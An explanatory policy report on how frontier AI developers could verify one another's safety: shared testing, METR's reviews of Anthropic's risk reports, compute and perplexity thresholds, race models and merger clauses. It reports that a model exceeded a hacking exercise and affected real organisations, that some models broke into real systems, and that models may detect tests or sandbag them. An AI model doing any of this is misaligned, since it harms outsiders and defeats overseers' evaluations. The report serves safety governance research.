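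Testing after release adds evidence that no earlier test can provide. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was very low. But METR would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

Developers that agree on a shared test also need to agree on how to contain it, because the test itself can be dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with its usual cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations. The institute has since stopped allowing internet access by default in these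 tests.

### Who tests, who sees the results, and what follows from failure

A developer knows its own models best but has the most to lose from a bad result. A rival has the expertise and a strong incentive to look for problems, but it could exaggerate what it finds or learn trade secrets. Government institutes can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking. Independent evaluators have less to gain from either result, as long as they don't depend on the developer for much of their income. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and hold no equity in the company they examine.

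A developer that picks its own evaluator can still pick a lenient one. To counter this, Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence and method as they can, so that other scientists can judge their work. She also thinks publication is the main way companies learn about one another's safety practices. Sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally awkward, and she says attempts to do so have proved very difficult.

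Publishing results is risky in a race, because evidence about a model's danger often reveals something about how to build it. Armstrong and colleagues' model also suggests that leaders cut safety when they can see a rival close behind. A reasonable compromise is to publish whether each safeguard is in place and how well it resisted attack, and to show capability results and training methods only to the evaluator and a regulator. Rivals would still learn what they need to know about the pledge.

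Developers should agree on the consequences of failure before testing begins. For a small fault, a deadline for repairs and a second inspection may be enough. A serious fault could require the company to suspend the model's internal use or delay its release. Retests should also be limited. If a test catches an unsafe model 80% of the time and the results of repeated attempts are independent, an unsafe model has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The evaluator should require a real change to the model or its safeguards before each new attempt, and publish the number of attempts.

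### The arrangements in place in 2026

The longest-running industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The agreement helps members address dangers they all want to avoid, but it does not include checks on whether they keep their pledges.

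In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some safeguards relaxed and published the results. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions on one test of factual accuracy. Rivals can evidently publish unflattering findings about each other without a breakdown in relations. But both companies had already released the models, so the exercise could not have uncovered a secret advance.

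Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models, some before release. They can use the same methods to compare companies and countries, as they did with Kimi K3, but they do not license models.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more force. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, commits signatories to letting qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models, with some exceptions, and to sending a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the underlying duties in the AI Act are binding. The reports go to the regulator, so they do little to reassure rivals directly.

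The closest thing to a shared audit so far is a pilot that METR ran in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess the risks from AI agents they used internally. One evaluator thus examined systems from four competitors over the same month, including some that customers might never see.

*OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in September that OpenAI had been working with its two main competitors on safety for several weeks. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, compared this to airlines' cooperation on safety and said that collective safety mattered more than first obtaining an exemption from competition law. The article mentions no common test, inspection or penalty, but it does mention a proposed exemption for sharing data about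 biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. An exemption that narrow might not cover an agreement to delay releases after a failed test.

### What METR could confirm about Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models, as of 15 July, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk.

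The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, but even this limited access changed their assessment. Examples missing from the public version suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. A rival with only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

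In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, which the team used to examine the danger that AI would take over AI research and speed it up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

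Rivals cannot check how METR reached its view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence was also open to more than one interpretation, so even with better access METR was left with some uncertainty, as were its readers.

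Outside reviewers are better at finding holes in an argument than at certifying that a model is safe. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report's February edition did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Preparing for a review can also reveal faults. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases of Claude breaking into real systems, and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January.

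These reviews are too slow to police a small safety measure. The misalignment review came out 97 days after the date the August report covered, and the previous report had appeared in February. On that timetable, a breach that began just after one report's coverage date could continue for about nine months before an outside reviewer commented on it, but the developer in the earlier example would be deterred only by discovery within seven months. An evaluator inside the company could report a missing classifier much sooner, if its contract allowed it to report before the next full review.

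### Tests that models recognize and models that outsiders never see

An AI model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 was about this possibility. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had not caught, and suspected there was more.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations that a test imitates. About 300 independent runs give a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once. If the model recognizes nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, the rate falls to 0.1% and the same chance takes about 3,000 runs. If it recognizes every test and behaves perfectly, no number of runs will reveal the misbehavior. Reading records of the model's real work avoids part of this problem, which is another reason to give evaluators access to internal systems. Capability tests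 have a similar weakness, because a model could deliberately do badly on them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists both hidden capabilities and undetected awareness of tests among its limitations.

Companies can also use models internally without releasing them. The August report disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. A test required only before release would never cover such a model, although its developer could use it to speed up research and pull ahead. A test required before internal use would cover it only if the company declared the model. An evaluator that can see the company's systems is much harder to deceive than one that receives a list of models, but a company determined to cheat could still restrict what the evaluator sees.

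### Why safety audits do not slow the race

Gan's model shows what audits could achieve if they worked well enough to make every developer spend more on safety. If developers put *s* per cent of their compute into safety research instead of the baseline 5%, safety knowledge grows

1/2 + 1/2 × √(*s*/5)

times as fast. The half of learning that needs dedicated compute has diminishing returns, so five times as much compute makes learning only 1.6 times as fast.

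| Safety share | Catastrophe probability if research stays at 50% | Research share when developers race | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability in the race | Catastrophe probability under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 65% | 59% | 17.1 months | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 46% | 75% | 15.8 months | 53.6% | 4.1% |

(The probabilities at a constant 50% and the takeoff periods for the higher safety shares are calculations from Gan's formulas.)

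Raising the safety share to 25% cuts the danger by 21 percentage points. It would have cut it by 29 points if developers had not sped up. They speed up because the extra safety knowledge makes each month of delay less valuable, while the reward for arriving early stays the same. Once research is safer, a month's delay at the old pace lowers the hazard by less than the racing hurdle of 8.25%, so developers go faster until the reduction from a month's delay reaches the hurdle again or they run out of compute. At a safety share of 25%, they run out, because research takes the remaining 75% and leaves no compute for customers.

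More productive safety research also leads developers to race faster. If each month of work produced 25% more safety knowledge and developers kept their old pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers would raise their research share to 61%, so the probability would fall only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain.

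The calculation imposes a safety share on every developer, so it does not show whether audits would raise that share. Gan had to set the share because developers in the model earn nothing from serving customers and, if free to choose, would move the compute used for that into safety. Real companies need revenue, so they could not put all their remaining compute into research and might give back less of the gain than the model implies. They could also relabel ordinary research as safety research to satisfy an auditor, which would make the initial gain smaller. Gan does not model how well auditors would detect this.

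An audit can help slow a race if it checks whether developers are keeping to a speed limit, because each developer bound by Gan's common rule could still gain by secretly speeding up.

### How nuclear companies inspect one another

The American nuclear industry has run shared inspections for more than four decades. Plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island showed that one company's failure could threaten them all. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes INPO as unusual because the industry oversees it but also gives it the authority to press individual members to change.

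INPO inspects each plant about once every two years, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Its teams include experienced staff from other companies. INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 4 and keeps the grades from the public. It also follows plants' performance data between visits. When it finds a large enough gap, it writes up an "area for improvement", as ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) explains.

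Secrecy makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes, but it also removes public pressure, so INPO relies on pressure from within the industry. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success mainly to chief executives' involvement and harsh private criticism. INPO can also go to the board of a company that resists. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, this pressure can lead to leadership changes and even a plant's shutdown. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority.

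Financial incentives add to this pressure. A plant's INPO rating affects its insurance costs, and the nuclear writer Jack Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, also requires all reactor owners to contribute to compensation after a sufficiently costly accident at any plant, so each owner has a financial interest in how carefully the others work. In the two-developer game, the law increases *d*, the loss that a company bears when someone skips a safety measure.

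American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time in the late 2000s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but better equipment and changes in regulation may have helped too. The figures measure reliability more directly than safety, but they show why owners might welcome INPO's advice, since a plant that breaks down less often earns more.

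Like the plant owners, AI developers could all face restrictions after a disaster at one company, but they lack most of the other conditions. When INPO began, most utilities sold electricity in their own territories and had little to lose by teaching one another. Even after some became competitors, Exelon could send a manager to help at an Entergy plant for a week. An AI company that did the same might give away its lead. Its evaluators also have to keep up with new models. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months, so an inspection every two years would miss several generations.

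INPO is also backed by a federal regulator that can close a plant. No American agency licenses frontier AI models, although the government's restrictions on Fable 5 in June showed that it can intervene. When a presidential commission considered an oil-industry version of INPO after the Deepwater Horizon spill, its co-chairman said any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported.

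Insurance may be the easiest missing condition to supply. American law does not make AI developers pay for one another's accidents, and they can operate without the kind of insurance that nuclear reactor operators must carry. If Congress required the leading developers to insure one another against large accidents, each would have a reason to demand inspections of the others. Their shared insurance pool could not pay for a catastrophe that ruined all of them, but it could make them care about the smaller failures that are likely to come first.

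## Designing compute thresholds and capability limits

Any law or agreement on AI safety has to specify which models it applies to, usually with a threshold. A threshold can determine which developers a rule covers, so that a university laboratory needn't file the same reports as OpenAI. It can trigger a duty, such as an outside test before release. It can also cap development, so that nobody may go past it for the time being. Mistakes matter most in a cap, because one set too low stops harmless work and one set too high slows nobody down, whereas a misplaced coverage threshold leads to a needless or missing report.

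### Thresholds in current law

The European Union, California and New York all count the arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties only for companies with annual revenue above $500 million | More than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million |
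| Main duties | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in immediate danger) | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours |
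| Enforcement | The Commission can demand information, test models, restrict or withdraw them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Dates | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

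The EU's threshold creates only a presumption that a model is risky. A developer can argue that its model is harmless, and the Commission can extend the rules to a smaller model it considers dangerous. All three laws use compute to decide coverage and trigger duties, and none caps development.

Amodei's plan for mandatory testing would also use a compute threshold. Models above it would need an outside test for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government would have the power to block unsafe models.

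### Why compute is easy to observe

A developer can calculate the compute for the main stage of training before it starts. For most language models, the number of operations is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

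Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip when these thresholds were set, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Reaching 10²⁶ operations within a month takes about 100,000 of these chips, which draw more than 100 megawatts. Few companies sell such chips, and a data centre of that size is visible from the air.

Outsiders can find out how many chips a company has more easily than how it uses them. The same data centre can train a model or serve customers, and a developer can spread one training run over several sites. Enforcing a compute threshold for a single model therefore depends on the developer's records, though a regulator can check whether they are plausible.

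### A threshold that loses its meaning

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

Suppose a legislature wants to cover any model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Training such a model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations when the law passes, so a threshold of 10²⁶ seems to leave a comfortable margin. After *t* months, the same model takes

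3 × 10²⁶ × 2^(−*t*/8)

operations.

| Time since the law passed | Operations needed | Does the law cover the model? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 1 year | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Barely |
| 2 years | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 3 years | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | No |

The model drops below the threshold after about 13 months, or after eight to 22 months across the estimated range. To keep the model covered, the legislature would have to lower the threshold by 65% a year, which would also cover smaller and smaller companies.

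The threshold also gets worse at identifying the leaders. If the largest training runs quadruple in compute every year, a run that was the world's largest when the law passed will be a sixteenth the size of the largest run two years later. A relative threshold would solve this problem by covering, for example, every developer that has used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest known run. But it would not cover developers that could reproduce an older dangerous capability with less compute than that.

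Legislators anticipated some need to update compute thresholds. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027.

A fixed cap on compute would slow progress without stopping it. Training compute is quadrupling every year and algorithmic efficiency is rising 2.8-fold, which together are equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute with unchanged algorithms. Under the cap, only the 2.8-fold gain would remain. Because capability has risen roughly with the logarithm of these combined gains, it would grow at 43% of its previous rate. The true figure may be lower, because finding better algorithms also takes large experiments.

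### Compute used after pretraining

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on later stages, such as reinforcement learning, and on training models with text written by other models. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were basing AI laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the way to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to other methods.

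The laws partly allow for this. California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU also counts the compute developers use to generate training text. But neither law counts the compute a model uses to answer questions. Suppose reinforcement learning adds 1% to a model's training compute and teaches it to write thirty times as much reasoning before it answers, which is roughly what happened with the first reasoning models. The laws would count the extra 1% but not the compute used for the longer reasoning, although much of the gain in capability comes from that reasoning.

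A compute threshold is still good enough for deciding who must report to a regulator. For a duty tied to a specific danger, it works better as a first filter, followed by a capability test to decide whether the duty applies.

### A wait before a model helps build its successor

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines five principles for legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI without human direction. Amodei still considers a pause on AI development infeasible and undesirable. Under his proposed speed limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Parekh, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

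The wait delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research *m* times as fast, a wait of *W* days costs

*W*(1 − 1/*m*)

days of progress.

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
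| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The burden is small when the new model barely speeds up research and large when AI is close to running the research itself. The rule therefore becomes stricter as the danger grows, without anyone having to revise it.

Even the short wait is expensive for a company that adopts it alone. If the new AI model doubles the speed of research, Anthropic loses a week each time it waits. At Gan's baseline values, that week is worth about 0.6% of Anthropic's stake, or $11 billion at the company's value on its first day of trading. If all three developers in Gan's model waited, each would lose only about 0.06% from arriving later.

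The weak point of a rule that makes developers wait before using a "much stronger" model is how it defines "much stronger." If the wait applied only to jumps of at least ten points on a capability index, a developer could build three models in a row, each eight points better than the last, and never have to wait. Measuring each jump from the last model that had completed a wait would close this gap. An evaluator inside the company could then check the access records to see whether researchers or their AI agents had used the new model before its wait ended.

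### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how intelligent AI systems may become, with safeguards in place before each step up. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* how to measure those steps.

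Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each position, the model gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarizes the company's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms per token, a loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.70 to about 50%.

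Pachocki proposes that developers promise not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specified milestone. He has not set the limits or the milestones.

Better pretraining algorithms lower a model's perplexity even when its compute stays the same, so a limit on perplexity would not erode the way the biological weapons threshold did. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), speaking personally, called perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute.

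It is hard to predict how much delay a given limit would cause. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's measurements of the loss of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take four and a half months at the recent rate and 2.7 years at the earlier one. Developers that agreed to stop at 0.70 therefore couldn't say what they were giving up without knowing which rate would continue.

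### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would encourage developers to get more out of that stage. They could also look for better ways to train models while the limit was in force.

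OpenAI's history supports the first objection. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, as Don't Worry About the Vase points out. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go more than slightly below GPT-4's loss, the limit would have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made until late 2025.

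Developers could also game a limit on loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. A less obvious trick would be to spoil the predictions for one token in a hundred. Giving those tokens 1/400 of the probability they should have would raise the measured loss by 0.06, enough to make a model at 0.70 look like one at 0.76. Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, or retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. Some changes would be harder to judge, such as a new training method that doesn't aim to predict the next token.

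Better training methods found while the limit held would build up unused, and developers could use them to advance quickly when the limit rose or somebody broke it. A thief could use them too. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on pretraining algorithms. They support OpenAI's proposal even without that addition, because it would gain some time and developers could improve the standard later. They think an outside body could easily build a shared test set, though Pachocki does not say who would judge compliance.

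Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit on loss alone. A limit that also covered the finished model's abilities would give developers less reason to shift effort to reinforcement learning. But it would be harder to agree on, because developers would have to choose the tests and keep replacing those that models had mastered.

### What a year's delay would achieve

Limiting the share of compute that goes into capability research avoids the need to measure capability. Gan calculated what happens if three developers accept a common limit that may delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months.

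| Rule | Compute in research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race without a limit | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Best common limit with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Best common limit with no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first 12 months of delay lower the probability of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, or 2.3 points a month. The next 39 months lower it by 41 points, or about one point a month. The first year therefore provides about 40% of the possible reduction in less than a quarter of the time. The result is similar if the race would have lasted 36 months instead of 18. In that case, the best limit is 10.9% of compute, and the probability falls from 75% to 43%.

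A limit that delayed developers by only a year would have to cut their research compute by 85%, because compute would keep growing in the meantime. Developers would have a reason to cheat, so the limit would need enforcement. A developer that saved a month by cheating would gain 2.75% of its stake, and Gan's results for less intense contests imply that it would lose only about 1.5% to the added hazard. Its net gain would be about 1.25%, or more than $6 billion for a company that expects to be worth $500 billion.

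Large violations should at least be easy to notice, because a company that went back to 50% would have to move more than two-fifths of its compute away from other uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate their compute, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee its actions. Independent evaluators inside Anthropic would monitor these figures. They would probably find classification hardest, since a company could label an experiment as safety work even if it also made the model more capable.

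### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

Governments can also influence developers through the price of compute, for example by taxing chips or subsidizing data centres. Jensen and colleagues asked whether cheaper compute would make developers safer. In their model, a developer's safety depends on the compute *X*ₛ it devotes to safety and the compute *X*ₚ it devotes to performance:

safety is proportional to *X*ₛ^*α* / *X*ₚ^(*θβ*)

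The numbers *α* and *β* describe how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and *θ* is the strength of the safety tax. If cheaper chips led a developer to double both kinds of compute, its safety would be multiplied by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). Cheaper compute therefore raises safety if *θ* is below *α*/*β* and lowers it if *θ* is above.

Jensen and colleagues measure safety as the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster. The table starts from odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of no disaster, and assumes that safety and performance both rise with the square root of compute.

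| Safety tax *θ* | Odds after doubling both kinds of compute | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 to 1 | 83% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 2.8 to 1 | 74% |

A general tax on compute would therefore be counterproductive where the safety tax is light, because developers would cut back on safety work too. A limit on capability research alone would avoid this. In the formula, reducing *X*ₚ without changing *X*ₛ raises safety whenever *θ* is positive.

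Subsidising compute for a single developer has less predictable effects. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. But a small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, even when the favoured developer is somewhat more careful than its rivals.

### Agreeing on a limit when the danger point is unknown

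*Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how people cooperate when going past some point brings disaster. The experiment put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips to a common effort. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost about €15. Students could propose a group target and pledge a contribution beforehand, but neither was binding.

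Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. If nine members gave 15 each, the tenth could avoid the disaster by also giving 15, at a cost of €6. These groups were playing an assurance game, and most of them avoided the disaster.

Other groups knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. An extra chip in that range lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The student who paid €1 for it gained only €0.20, made up of €0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 return on every chip, while the group as a whole gained €2. The uncertainty turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, and these groups typically contributed fewer than 100 chips.

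Uncertainty about the size of the loss did much less harm to cooperation. Groups that knew the threshold but not whether they would lose €10, €20 or something in between still cooperated well.

Given the payoffs, an expensive chip was worth buying only if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than about 6.3 percentage points. For that to happen, the students had to know the threshold to within about 5% on either side of 150, a range of fewer than 16 chips. In a second experiment (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied this range and found that cooperation differed sharply between narrow and wide ranges.

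Nobody knows to within 5% how much compute or how low a loss would make AI catastrophic. OpenAI's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is narrow, but it is a forecast of when new abilities will appear, and those abilities might be harmless. Better estimates of how bad a catastrophe would be are unlikely to solve the problem, because AI developers also disagree about where the danger begins.

A law can set a precise limit even when no one knows exactly where the danger begins. Developers would then know what they had to do, but they would have less reason to do it, because crossing the limit would not itself cause a disaster. A penalty can make up for this. In the experiment, a guaranteed fine of €15 for falling short of 150 chips would have given the students the same incentives as a known threshold.

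### Why oil tankers obeyed one rule and broke another

How well a penalty deters violations depends on how easily inspectors can detect them. In *Regime Design Matters* (1994), the political scientist Ronald Mitchell compared two kinds of international rule against oil pollution from tankers. After delivering their oil, tankers commonly filled their cargo tanks with seawater for stability, then pumped the oily water into the sea before taking on the next cargo. One kind of rule limited how much oil a ship could discharge per mile. The other required equipment that reduced the pollution, such as separate tanks for the seawater.

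Crews often ignored the discharge limits. They could pump out the water far from shore or at night, and even if an aircraft found an oil slick, it was hard to prove which ship had left it. The equipment rules worked much better. By 1991, well over 90% of the tankers they covered had the required equipment, although separate tanks made ships more expensive to build and left less room for oil.

An inspector in port could see whether a ship had separate tanks, and the port's government could detain a ship without them. Violations were also difficult because an owner would have needed a shipbuilder to build an illegal ship, a classification society to certify it and an insurer to cover it. Once installed, the separate tanks left the ship with much less oily water to discharge.

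A limit on perplexity is more like the discharge limit, because the developer measures it and a violation leaves little trace outside the company. Amodei's wait could work more like the equipment rule. A company could build a software lock that kept its researchers and AI agents from using a new model until the wait was over, and an inspector could test the lock. Software is easier to bypass than a steel tank, so the inspector would also need access records that the company's engineers could not alter.

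## Designing merger, assistance and profit-sharing clauses

A speed limit doesn't reduce the prize for winning, so someone has to keep checking for cheating. Developers could instead agree to change the size of the prize or how many of them compete for it.

### The promise in OpenAI's charter

The best-known promise of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. By AGI, OpenAI meant highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people.

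OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger for assisting a rival and left the details to "case-by-case agreements". This trigger is hard to apply in a close race. If OpenAI and a rival each have a 60% chance of success within two years, the rival meets the condition but may not be ahead. If three rivals meet it, OpenAI has to choose which one to assist. If they have all made the same promise, each could be waiting to assist another.

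The charter doesn't say who decides, so OpenAI's own leaders would have had to declare a competitor both closer to success and trustworthy. Such a declaration seems unlikely given the intense rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, without which the generative AI boom might have come later, as Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls the company and could in theory take a more detached view. But according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' campaign site, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026.

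In OpenAI's promise, "assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over chips, staff and model weights. OpenAI made the promise to no one in particular, and no rival signed it or gave anything in return, so it is hard to see who could have sued OpenAI for breaking it.

Even a signed contract clause triggered by AGI is difficult to keep in force. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces one under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies reportedly defined AGI in 2023 as the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any claim to have reached AGI. Six months later they made the payments between them independent of technical progress, which Willison took to be the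 end of the clause.

A usable assistance clause would need named signatories, a trigger that outsiders can measure, and a judge who works for none of the signatories. It should also specify what help is owed and what the developer that steps aside gets in return.

### What remains of the promise

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that leave out the promise (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*). In the closest passage, Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could lead to a joint pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing. Desmarais, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that the company would no longer step aside.

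OpenAI did not withdraw the charter when it published the principles, and the old text was still on its website in June. But in its public policy agenda that month, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the guide to its work. In November, Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". A company that believes this has a reason not to merge into a competitor, and no rival should count on the 2018 promise.

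### How a merger changes the race

When one developer joins another, each remaining developer has fewer rivals to take the prize from and bears a larger share of the danger it creates. Gan calculated the effect. The last row of the table shows a single developer, which has nobody to race, so the result is the same as under a common rule.

| Developers | Racing hurdle per month | Compute in research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
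|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The last mergers help the most. Going from five developers to four changes nothing, because in both cases the developers put as much compute into research as the model allows.

If the developers believed these probabilities, they would expect to gain a lot from going from three developers to two. Suppose one stepped aside but kept its existing business and a right to a third of the prize. Its expected payoff would rise by more than 80%, because the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise from 25% to 47%.

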